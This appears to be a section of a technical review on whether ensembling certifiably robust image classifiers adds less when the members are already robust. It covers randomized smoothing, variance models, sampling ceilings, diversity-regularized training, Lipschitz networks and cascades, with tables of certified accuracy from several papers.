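The relative gain falls slowly from 50%, when members' pA is barely above one half, towards 41% as pA nears 1. Near that limit, the vote turns a small error share q into about 3q², and squaring a tiny error share multiplies Φ⁻¹ by roughly √2. The absolute gain keeps growing, from 0.13σ in the first row to 1.44σ in the last.

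Voting increases the lead of whichever class is ahead, even if that class is wrong. If each member predicts the true class on only 40% of the copies, the majority vote predicts it on 35%, so the wrong class gets a larger radius.

### Clean and noise components

Networks trained on the same data don't err independently. Horváth and colleagues model how much their errors overlap by splitting each member's output at a fixed input into two parts. The clean component is the output on the unaltered input. This output varies between members because each is trained with its own random seed. The noise component is the change in output that the added noise causes. They assume this change averages to zero and is independent of the clean component.

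Consider the lead of A over one rival class, measured in raw outputs. Let v be the variance of its noise component in each member, and let ζ be the correlation between the noise components of any two members. The sum over k members has k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ζv. Averaging divides the sum by k, and so its variance by k². The ensemble's variance as a fraction of one member's is therefore

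(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

This fraction is 1/k when the members are uncorrelated (ζ = 0) and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As k grows, it approaches ζ, so adding members cannot remove the noise they all share. The same formula holds for the clean component, with its own correlation.

Averaging reduces the spread of the lead without changing its expected value. If the expected lead is positive, it falls below zero on fewer noisy copies, so A wins more often. Chebyshev's inequality implies that, for any distribution, the share of copies on which a rival overtakes A is at most the variance of A's lead over that rival divided by the square of its mean. Summing this bound over all rivals gives an upper bound on 1 − pA. If the expected lead is negative, averaging makes A lose more often.

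Horváth and colleagues estimated the correlations from 50 noise-trained ResNet20s at σ = 0.25 and found about 0 for the clean component and 0.82 for the noise component. So the networks' outputs on a clean image vary independently from seed to seed, but a given pattern of noise shifts most of them in the same direction.

The assumptions were checked by running the 50 networks on 100 images with 1,000 noise patterns each. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and reasonably well at σ = 1, where the changes that noise causes in a network's output no longer average to zero around the clean output. Redefining the clean component as the network's average output over the noisy copies restores the fit.

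### Robust members gain as much as weak ones

With two classes and Gaussian noise components, the model gives the radius directly. Let m be a member's lead on the clean input. The lead stays positive on a share pA = Φ(m/√v) of the noisy copies, so the radius is

σΦ⁻¹(pA) = σm/√v.

If all k members have the same m, averaging leaves m alone and shrinks v by the fraction above. The radius is therefore multiplied by

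√(k / (1 + ζ(k − 1))).

For ζ = 0.8 and k = 10 this is √(10/8.2), or about 1.10.

The lead m doesn't appear in this factor, so in this model the relative gain does not shrink as the members become more robust, and the absolute gain grows in proportion to their radius. Averaging raises a radius of 0.5σ to 0.55σ and a radius of 3σ to 3.31σ. Horváth and colleagues correctly remark that the same reduction in variance raises pA by less when the input is further from the decision boundary. The relative gain in radius still doesn't shrink, because the radius depends on Φ⁻¹(pA), and Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as pA approaches 1.

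The correlation ζ also has a geometric meaning. Suppose the members' leads are linear around the input, with gradients of equal length. Noise ε changes each lead by the inner product of its gradient with ε, and the correlation between two such changes is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A correlation of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. At 90 degrees, ζ is zero and two members gain a factor of √2, just like the earlier pair whose leads depended on different coordinates. The smoothed ensemble captures that gain simply by counting. (Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear two-class classifier doesn't change its predictions, and that the certified radius is then the true distance to the boundary.)

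Yang and colleagues derive a similar condition in a different way. They prove that an averaged ensemble is robust if its leads are large and the average of its members' gradients is small. That average is small when the gradients point in different directions.

### When the best member still wins

Real members have different clean leads. If their noise variances are equal, the ensemble's radius in the two-class model is the same factor times the mean of the members' radii, where the radius of any member that predicts the other class counts as negative. For example, if two members have radii of σ and 2σ and a correlation of ζ = 0.82, the mean is 1.5σ and the factor is 1.05, so the ensemble's radius is 1.57σ, well below the better member's 2σ. At this correlation, an ensemble of any size has a larger radius than its best member at an input only if that member's radius is less than about 10%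 above the mean.

This makes one of Horváth and colleagues' figures hard to interpret. For an example image, they calculate that going from one ResNet20 to an ensemble of 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%. With a correlation of 0.82, the noise component can account for an increase of only about 10%. The calculation pools the noise with the differences between training runs, and averaging 50 networks almost eliminates those differences because they are uncorrelated. But a deployed network's clean output is the same for every noisy copy of the image. The pooled baseline behaves like a system that draws a new network for each copy, which has a smaller radius than a typical network that classifies the image correctly.

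The two-class model also seems to underestimate the benefit on real images. With ζ = 0.82, it predicts that an ensemble of five networks has an ACR at most 8% above the networks' average, but ensembles of five ResNet20s at σ = 0.25 gained 15%. The model would need a correlation of about 0.70 to match this. Horváth and colleagues estimated the covariances from a single randomly chosen image, so 0.82 may not be typical. Another likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If one member's lead is smallest over cats and another's is smallest over deer, averaging raises the smallest lead as well as reducing the noise.

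### Correlated errors

If the size of the members' radii doesn't limit the relative gain, their correlation still can. The model's factor for the radius depends on it as follows:

| Correlation ζ | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

At high correlations, the first few members provide most of the benefit. Robust members would gain less from ensembling than weak ones if robustness training also made networks respond more similarly to noise. This is plausible because heavy noise destroys fine detail and may force all networks to rely on the same coarse features. The estimate of 0.82 comes from one training method at one noise level, so it can't show whether robustness training has this effect.

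Liu and colleagues extend the model to members trained by different methods. If α is the largest variance of any member's lead and β is the largest covariance between two members' leads, the variance of the lead in an equal-weight average of k members is at most β + (α − β)/k, which approaches β as k grows. Mixing training methods therefore helps if networks from different methods are less correlated than networks from the same one.

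The covariance of two quantities never exceeds the larger of their variances, so β can't be larger than α, and the ensembling failure they also warn about in that case can't happen. A more realistic way to fail is to add a much noisier member. Suppose two members each have a clean lead of 1, and their noise components have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.8. Their radii are σ and 0.33σ. The average has a standard deviation of 1.92 and a radius of 0.52σ, which is almost half lower than the radius of the first member alone.

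### The ceiling set by sampling

The radii above assume that pA is known exactly. In practice, the lower bound on pA stays below 1 even if all n noisy copies get the same class. If the true pA were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ. A procedure with an error probability of α can only rule out values of p for which pⁿ is below α, so the best possible lower bound is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that anyone can certify this way is

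σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001), this ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The ceiling on the certified radius is the same for a single network and an ensemble, so it reduces the gain from ensembling most when the members are already robust. Three independent members with pA = 0.999 have a true radius of 3.09σ each and 4.53σ together. With 100,000 noisy copies, the ensemble can't certify more than 3.81σ, which cuts the gain from 46% to 23%. If a member is already at the ceiling, ensembling can't increase its certified radius, even if it raises the true pA.

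Many images are close enough to the ceiling for it to limit their gains. Horváth and colleagues certified a ResNet110 trained with consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image. At σ = 0.25, 46.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images had a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least 0.75, or 3σ. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, none of these radii could grow by more than 27%. An experiment on such networks would therefore show smaller gains for robust members even if the variance model were exactly right.

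### More members or more noisy copies

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation per noisy copy as one network. With the same computation, the single network could process ten times as many copies, which would tighten the lower bound on pA but leave pA itself unchanged. For a network with pA = 0.8, the radius from 100,000 copies is typically 0.83σ. Infinitely many copies would raise it only to 0.84σ, while an ensemble of three independent members would raise it to 1.26σ.

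Horváth and colleagues compared the two options on trained networks. The figures are ACRs:

| Networks | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, same computation as the ensemble | Ensemble, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training, σ = 0.5, ten members | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training, σ = 0.5, ten members | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, consistency training, σ = 1, three members | 1.022 | 1.060 | 1.108 |

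Extra copies recover only 15% of the ensemble's gain in the first row, but 92% in the second, where the single network is much more robust. Horváth and colleagues correctly describe the effect of extra copies as marginal at most radii, but that description doesn't show how close the two ACRs are.

The ceiling explains the second row. Using a million copies instead of 100,000 raises it from 1.90 to about 2.17 at σ = 0.5. The single network then certifies 14.6% of the images at radius 2.0, where it could certify none with 100,000 copies, and this accounts for most of its increase in ACR. Below the old ceiling, little changes. At radius 1.5, certified accuracy rises from 22.4% to 23.0% with more copies, compared with 26.2% for the ensemble. The ensemble is therefore usually the better use of computation for radii that 100,000 copies can certify, but larger radii require more copies. An ensemble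 that processed a million copies would also have the higher ceiling, but would need ten times the computation.

The ensemble also needs more training, but its certification can be made faster. Horváth and colleagues run the members in order of accuracy and stop early if the first few agree on a class. Whether they stop depends only on the noisy copy, so the combined system is still an ordinary base classifier and the certificate remains valid. For ten consistency-trained ResNet110s at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two agreed made certification 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the gain in ACR.

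## Measured gains for weak and strong members

In the variance model, robust members gain as much from a smoothed ensemble as weak ones, but when the members are trained networks, those with stronger training usually gain less.

The clearest comparison comes from Horváth and colleagues, who built ensembles of ten ResNet110s for CIFAR-10 using plain noise training, consistency training, or the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, which alters each training image to fool the smoothed classifier. The table gives average certified radii. The single network is the member that did best on separate validation images.

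| σ | Training | One network | Ten networks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise | 0.450 | 0.541 | 20% |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.546 | 0.583 | 7% |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 0.527 | 0.560 | 6% |
| 0.5 | Noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| 1 | Noise | 0.532 | 0.607 | 14% |
| 1 | Consistency | 0.778 | 0.809 | 4% |
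| 1 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% |

At every noise level, the noise-trained networks start lowest and gain most, in absolute as well as relative terms. (The abstract puts the gains at 5% to 21%, which leaves out the smallest ones here.)

Ensembling helps networks trained with noise more than networks trained with consistency regularization, and the difference is far too large to come from random variation in training. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 ResNet20s with each method at σ = 0.25 and grouped each set into ten ensembles of five. The mean ACR rose from 0.435 to 0.499 with noise training, a gain of 0.064, and from 0.520 to 0.545 with consistency training, a gain of about 0.024. The standard deviation across networks or ensembles was never above 0.005.

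The members' ACR doesn't determine the gain by itself. At σ = 0.5, the consistency-trained and adversarially trained networks have almost identical ACRs, but the consistency-trained ensemble gains twice as much. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes networks react more alike to noise, though this is a guess.

A small test with mixed members fits the guess. One adversarially trained network (ACR 0.542) and one consistency-trained network (0.546) together reached 0.572, a 5% gain, while three consistency-trained ResNet20s gained 3%. Adding a weaker third network (0.518) to the mixture lowered its ACR to 0.567. Horváth and colleagues conclude that mixing training methods helps less than combining similar networks, but they compare mixtures of two or three networks with ensembles of ten.

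### ImageNet, and where the pattern breaks

On ImageNet, the ensembles have three ResNet50s:

| σ | Training | Best member | Three networks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Consistency | 0.516 | 0.545 | 6% |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 0.806 | 0.868 | 8% |
| 1 | Noise | 0.856 | 0.968 | 13% |
| 1 | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| 1 | Adversarial | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The paper's main results list 0.875 for a single noise-trained network at σ = 1, but that network isn't in the ensemble. The three members score 0.849, 0.856 and 0.839. The ensemble's gain is 13% over the best member, compared with 11% over the network in the main results.

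The three training methods rank in the same order at σ = 1 as on CIFAR-10. The figure for adversarial training is the least reliable because its three networks were trained against attacks of different sizes and differ in strength. The weakest has an ACR of only 0.927. Their ensemble classifies 38.6% of images correctly at radius zero, less than the best member's 40.6%.

The pattern does not hold when anything other than the training method changes. Consistency-trained members at σ = 1 are stronger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 (1.022 against 0.778), yet three of them gain 8% on ImageNet while ten gain 4% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's thousand classes may give the members more ways to complement each other. Larger networks can also gain more despite being stronger. With consistency training at σ = 0.25, fifty ResNet20s gain 4% over a single network with an ACR of 0.528, while ten of the larger and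 slightly stronger ResNet110s gain 7%. The effect of noise level depends on the dataset, since the gain with consistency training rises with σ on ImageNet and falls on CIFAR-10.

The evidence suggests only that, for a given dataset, architecture and noise level, an ensemble tends to add less when its members have had better robustness training.

### Gains at each radius

Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy for ensembles of three ResNet110s on CIFAR-10. Their figures appear to use the best of three noise levels at each radius, while those of Horváth and colleagues below are all for ten members at σ = 0.5. The entries are gains over a single network, in percentage points:

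| Radius | Ten members, noise | Ten members, consistency | Ten members, adversarial | Three members, noise | Three members, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.25 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
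| 1.75 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Both sets of measurements show the weak members well ahead between radii of 0.5 and 1.0. By 1.5 the advantage has mostly gone. (Horváth and colleagues tested 500 images, so 0.2 points is a single image and the small entries mean little.)

The sampling ceiling, which lies at 1.90 for σ = 0.5, can't explain the difference in the middle of the table.

The near tie at radius 1.5 is partly an artefact of counting images. A gain in certified accuracy depends on how many images have certified radii just below the required one, and noise-trained networks have few near 1.5. The gain can also be measured by comparing the radii at which a single network and the ensemble certify the same share of images. The noise-trained ensemble certifies 15.0% of images at radius 1.5, while a single network certifies that share only up to about 1.24, by interpolation between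 the published values. The ensemble's radius is therefore 21% larger. The same comparison gives gains of 9% for consistency training and 12% for adversarial training. At radius 0.75, the gains are 35% for noise training, 16% for consistency training and 11% for adversarial training. In Yang and colleagues' results at radius 1.5, they are about 9% for noise training and 6% for adversarial training.

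The variance model predicts that an ensemble of ten members with a correlation of 0.8 has radii 10% larger than a single member's. The ensemble of strongly trained networks comes fairly close to that gain, and the noise-trained ensemble exceeds it. Some of the excess probably comes from the ensemble correcting mistakes that a single network makes. At radius zero, the noise-trained ensemble is 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a single network, whereas the adversarially trained ensemble is no more accurate.

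On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points for noise-trained members and 0.6 to 1.6 for adversarially trained ones. The weaker, noise-trained members gained more at every radius except 0.5, but the two gains never differed by more than one point. They describe the gains from ordinary ensembles as negligible and usually below 2 points, which is accurate for ImageNet but not for noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10.

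### What the average certified radius hides

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They reviewed papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that claimed a new best result with a customised model. Seven of the ten, including the paper by Horváth and colleagues, relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

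To show how easily a method can raise ACR, Sun and colleagues trained networks mainly on easy images. After a warm-up period, they discarded the training images that the network usually misclassified under noise, sampled the easiest remaining images more often, and searched for noise that still caused errors. At σ = 0.5, one such network reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.756 for the ten-member consistency ensemble. It classified only 59.3% of images correctly at radius zero, compared with 68.7% for their noise-trained network and 65.0% for the ensemble. The two papers' set-ups differ, so these ACRs don't rank the methods, but they show that a single network can match the ensemble on this metric by sacrificing accuracy on hard images.

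Does this undermine the comparison between weak and strong members? ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, so the published figures show roughly which radii a gain comes from. Here is the split for the ten-member ensembles at σ = 1, with straight lines between the published points:

| Training | Gain in ACR | Part from radii up to 2.5 | Part from radii above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
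| Noise | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| Consistency | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

With consistency training, about 70% of the gain comes from radii above 2.5. The single network and the ensemble both certify 14.6% of images at radius 2.5, so the ensemble mainly enlarged radii that were already very large, on images where pA was already above 0.993.

Those larger radii are real, and they matter to anyone who needs protection against changes of size 3. But at radii up to 2.5, the noise-trained ensemble gained about eight times as much as the consistency-trained one, compared with only 2.4 times when measured by ACR. ACR's bias towards easy images makes the gain from strong members look larger, so correcting for it makes the difference between weak and strong members clearer.

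### Diversity Regularized Training

The ensembles described so far combine separately trained networks. Yang and colleagues also trained members together to complement each other, a method they call Diversity Regularized Training (DRT). They derived it from a theorem about when an averaged classifier is robust.

The theorem needs a limit on curvature. A score is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For a given rival class, let m be the average of the members' leads at the input, and let G be the length of the average of those leads' gradients. With equal weights, Theorem 1 guarantees that the rival can't overtake within a radius r if

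rG + βr² ≤ m.

It also proves that the ensemble isn't robust at radius r if

rG − βr² > m.

If the lead were linear, moving a distance r in the worst direction would reduce it by rG. The lead is the difference between two β-smooth scores, so curvature can raise or lower this reduction by at most βr².

Suppose one network has a lead of 0.6 with a gradient of length 1, and β is 0.1. The theorem guarantees a radius of 0.57 and rules out anything above 0.64. If we average two such networks whose gradients are at right angles, the lead is still 0.6, but G falls to 0.71 and the guaranteed radius rises to 0.77. Since neither member's radius can exceed 0.64, the ensemble's is certain to be larger than both.

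Diverse gradients aren't strictly necessary for robustness, because two identical networks with very flat scores also have a small G. Yang and colleagues nevertheless summarise the theorem by calling large leads and diverse gradients necessary and sufficient.

DRT adds two terms to the training loss for every pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly:

- The gradient-diversity loss is the length of the sum of the two members' lead gradients, each taken against that member's own runner-up. Two gradients of length 1 give 1.91 at an angle of 35 degrees, 1.41 at a right angle and 0 if they point in opposite directions.
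- The confidence-margin loss is the negative of the sum of the two leads, so reducing it widens them.

The gradient term rewards gradients that are short as well as gradients that point in different directions. Yang and colleagues chose this form because, they argue, penalising length alone would hurt accuracy and penalising the angle alone is hard in practice. But the term matches the theorem only approximately. If one member's runner-up is "cat" and the other's is "deer", the sum of their gradients isn't the gradient of any single lead in the ensemble. DRT also doesn't push members towards different runner-ups, which Proposition 8 requires.

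The theorem covers only small radii. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging a network's scores over Gaussian noise makes them β-smooth with β = 2/σ². Since a lead can't exceed 1, the guarantee requires 2r²/σ² ≤ 1, which limits r to about 0.71σ. The largest noise level tested on CIFAR-10 was σ = 1, so the theorem covers radii only up to about 0.71 there, while DRT's largest gains are at radii above 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition becomes coarse at large radii and rely on experiments for those. The certificates are still valid because they come from the usual smoothing procedure.

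These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Ordinary ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise | DRT ensemble | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial | One network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
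| Adversarial | DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

At radius 1.5, DRT raises the adversarially trained ensemble's certified accuracy from 24.2% to 30.3%, nearly three times the improvement that ordinary averaging gave over one network. The noise-trained ensemble gains more, rising from 15.9% to 24.9%. Its accuracy is then slightly higher than that of the adversarially trained ensemble without DRT, and DRT with noise training takes about half as long as adversarial training.

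On ImageNet, DRT lowers accuracy at radius zero. With adversarial training, accuracy falls from 55.2% for the ordinary ensemble to 49.8% with DRT, which is also below the 54.6% of a single network. With noise training, it falls from 58.2% to 52.2%. The adversarially trained DRT ensemble matches the ordinary one at radius 1.0, where both certify 44.4%, and is 2.8 points higher at radius 2.5. Sun and colleagues list this paper among those that improve certified accuracy at every radius, which is true of its CIFAR-10 results but not of its ImageNet results.

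Yang and colleagues removed each of DRT's two losses in turn and found that both help, with the gradient term contributing more at large radii. But that term also shortens each member's gradients, which could make every member more robust by itself. The main results compare DRT ensembles with ordinary networks, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from members complementing each other. Comparing a DRT ensemble with its own best member would separate the two effects.

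### Large leads raise the radius but not the relative gain

Yang and colleagues' DRT tries to enlarge the members' prediction gaps, while Petrov and colleagues show that members with large gaps can gain little from ensembling. Both can be right, because Yang and colleagues study how large the ensemble's certified radius is, and Petrov and colleagues study how far it exceeds the best member's.

With linear leads (β = 0), Theorem 1 agrees with the variance model. If all members have the same lead m over a single rival class, with gradients of length ℓ, each member's radius is m/ℓ and the ensemble's is m/G. Doubling the leads doubles every radius but doesn't change the relative gain. The confidence-margin loss therefore increases the radii of the members and the ensemble together, while the gradient-diversity loss can make the ensemble's radius larger than its members'.

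Petrov and colleagues' limit on large gaps doesn't apply to a smoothed ensemble, because the share of noisy copies of an input that the ensemble classifies correctly reflects any cancellation between its members' gradients.

Large leads therefore count in a training method's favor, even if they make the ensemble's relative advantage look smaller. The right baseline for deciding whether an ensemble is worth several times the computation is a single network trained equally well.

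### Newer ensembles and stronger single classifiers

Horváth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues reported the best results available in 2022, but both have since been surpassed. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent ensemble with five members. Each member learns from the softened class probabilities of a separate teacher network, and the full version also trains each member with its own noise level. The ensemble combines the members' outputs for each noisy copy of the input before choosing a class, so it is a smoothed ensemble. One variant weights each member by its certified accuracy on validation images. Another uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs, which limits the influence of a single outlier.

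Sadig and colleagues compared CEAR with one noise-trained network and with SWEEN, the weighted smoothed ensemble of Liu, Feng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, taking the best noise level and variant at each radius, certified accuracy in percent was:

| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 59 | 38 | 28 | 15 | 6 |
| SWEEN | 61 | 46 | 34 | 20 | 9 |
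| CEAR | 65 | 51 | 36 | 25 | 15 |

CEAR's gains are large, but they start from a weak baseline. At radius 1.0, CEAR raised certified accuracy from 15% to 25%, which is barely better than the 23.1% that Yang and colleagues' older noise-trained network certified on its own. CEAR also changes the training, the noise levels and the voting rule together. Varying the noise helps at large radii, raising the weighted variant's certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 8% to 15% when σ = 1. This could be because the members become more diverse, or because some of them trained on heavier noise. The comparison has no adversarially trained members, so it fits the finding that weak members gain a lot but can't show whether strong ones gain less.

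Single classifiers have since overtaken the 2022 ensembles. They run each noisy copy of the input through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and then classify the result with a second network. The two networks together form the base classifier.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved this approach by adjusting the added noise until the denoised image misleads the classifier, then training the classifier on that image. On CIFAR-10, a single ResNet110 with a denoiser certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 60.2% and 39.5% for the adversarially trained DRT ensemble. At radius 0.25, the two types of classifier certify about the same share of images.

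The difference is larger on ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, though on only 100 images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% and 52.4% for an off-the-shelf classifier behind a denoiser. The best of Yang and colleagues' ensembles reached 50.2% and 44.4%. Size accounts for some of this difference, since the off-the-shelf system has about 860 million parameters and three ResNet50s have about 77 million.

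None of these papers averages several of the new classifiers. In the closest test, an early one, Horváth and colleagues put four older denoisers in front of the same ResNet110 at σ = 0.25. The ACR rose from 0.378 for the best single denoiser to 0.445 for all four, a gain of 18%. The best single denoiser was weaker than any single network in the CIFAR-10 comparison at the same noise level, so the large gain fits the pattern that weaker members gain more. If the pattern continues, today's much stronger denoised classifiers would gain less.

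## Lipschitz networks and other ways of combining classifiers

Lipschitz networks get their certificates from their layers instead of from added noise. Each layer usually has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, with a bound of L = 1. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, the certified radius is the raw gap (the prediction gap before any normalisation) divided by √2·L for Euclidean distance, or by 2L for ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

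Theorem 4 doesn't require normalised scores, so its limit still applies. When several such networks share the same bound L and agree on the top two classes, averaging their raw scores averages their gaps and therefore their radii. The ensemble's radius then can't exceed the largest radius among its members.

Some certifiers use more than one Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a method that computes a separate constant for each pair of classes from the layers' weight matrices. With such constants, an average can have a larger certified radius than its best member if different rival classes limit the members' radii, as in the earlier examples with uneven sensitivities.

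### Why large raw gaps don't rule out a gain

Propositions 3 and 7 don't apply to raw scores because both require gaps of at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz network needs a raw gap of at least 1.41 to certify a Euclidean radius of 1.

Suppose two 1-Lipschitz members agree on the top class and give the raw scores (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2). Each has a gap of 1, and their average, (3, 1, 1), has a gap of 2. If the scores are ten times larger and the members are still 1-Lipschitz, averaging raises the gap from 10 to 20. The radius doubles in both cases, so the relative gain is the same for the more robust members.

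Converting the raw scores to probabilities with softmax would restore the limit on gaps but weaken the certificate. With two classes, softmax turns a raw gap m into a normalised gap of tanh(m/2), and the Euclidean radius computed from it is √2·tanh(m/2)/L. For L = 1 and a raw gap of 10, this gives a radius of 1.41, while the raw scores give 7.07.

One step in the proof of Proposition 7 still holds without normalisation. If an average of two members has a larger radius than both, its radius can't exceed either member's largest radius against any single rival class. In the example with scores (3, 2, 0), this bound still allows a radius three times the member's own.

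The distance between images of different classes also limits the radius, but not by much in practice. Li, Xin and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, put this distance at 54 for CIFAR-10, apparently in brightness steps out of 255. Even two images that close could each have a radius of 27 steps, more than three times the 8 steps at which certified accuracy is usually measured.

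### Small networks gain and large ones don't

Li and colleagues tested ensembles of ℓ∞-distance networks. Each neuron in such a network computes the largest difference between a coordinate of its input and the matching learned weight, then adds a constant. If no coordinate of the input changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz.

The small networks have about 0.7 million parameters and the large ones about 84 million. These are their certified accuracies in percent:

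| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Members | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | Ten small | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | Ten small | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ten small | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ten small | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Five large | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Five large | 79.0 | 78.5 |

The CIFAR-10 gain is doubtful because the ensemble's reported certified accuracy is higher than its accuracy under attack, which was 31.4%. This is impossible, since a certified image must survive every attack within the radius. If the single network's figure is right, the true gain is at most 1.8 points. The single network for MNIST has the same problem, with 75.3% under attack and 75.8% certified. The Fashion-MNIST gain of 6 points has no such inconsistency.

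A theorem by Li and colleagues suggests how averaging networks can raise certified accuracy even if the ensemble's lead at each image is no larger than its best member's. They treat each network's lead at an image as a random draw around some mean, and show that averaging more networks brings the ensemble's lead closer to that mean. Averaging therefore makes certification more likely when the mean is above the lead the certificate requires, and less likely when it is below. Suppose the required lead is 0.3, and the networks' leads vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean is 0.35, a single network certifies the image 69% of the time and an average of ten does so 94% of the time. If the mean is 0.25, the figures are 31% and 6%.

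The large ensembles lost certified accuracy, but their accuracy under attack rose from 93.9% to 95.0% on MNIST and from 80.5% to 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The ensembles may be more robust than their certificates show, or just harder to fool with that particular attack.

With two classes, a single Lipschitz network can in principle do anything an ensemble of them can, since Brau and colleagues report proofs that some 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Any advantage of an ensemble must then come from easier training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, which makes large prediction gaps hard to learn. This should affect small networks most, which may be why they gained from averaging.

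*LOTOS* (2024) conjectures that tighter Lipschitz constraints also bring the members' decision boundaries closer together, so that an attack on one member more often fools another. It tested this on three ResNet-18 networks by lowering the limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The test used attacks rather than certificates, so it can't show how much certified radius an ensemble would lose.

There seem to be no comparable tests of newer 1-Lipschitz networks. The 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers ten years of these networks without discussing ensembles, and the recent ensemble by Sadig and colleagues gets its certificates from smoothing.

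### Picking the member with the largest certificate

An ensemble that uses whichever member has the largest certified radius at an input can't report that radius as its own, because it may select a different member at a nearby input.

Suppose the input is one-dimensional. The first member predicts "cat" to the left of 1 and "dog" to the right. The second predicts "cat" to the left of −0.5 and "dog" to the right. At 0, the first member has a radius of 1 and the second has 0.5, so the rule picks "cat" and reports a radius of 1. At 0.3, the radii are 0.7 and 0.8, so the rule picks "dog". Both certificates are correct and neither member changes its prediction between 0 and 0.3, but the combined prediction flips at 0.25.

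With two classes and two equally sensitive members, this rule always predicts the same class as equal-weight averaging, because the member with the larger lead determines which class has the larger sum. Its valid certificate is therefore the same as the average's. In the example, that certificate is 0.25, the mean of 1 and −0.5, where the radius of the member that predicts "dog" counts as negative.

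A cascade tries the members in a fixed order instead. For a required radius ε, it uses the first member that can certify its own prediction, or the last member if none can. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can give false certificates even if every member's certificates are correct. Its counterexample has two members and two inputs less than ε apart. At the first input, the first member has no certificate and the second member certifies class A, so the cascade certifies A. At the second input, the first member certifies class B, so the cascade predicts B.

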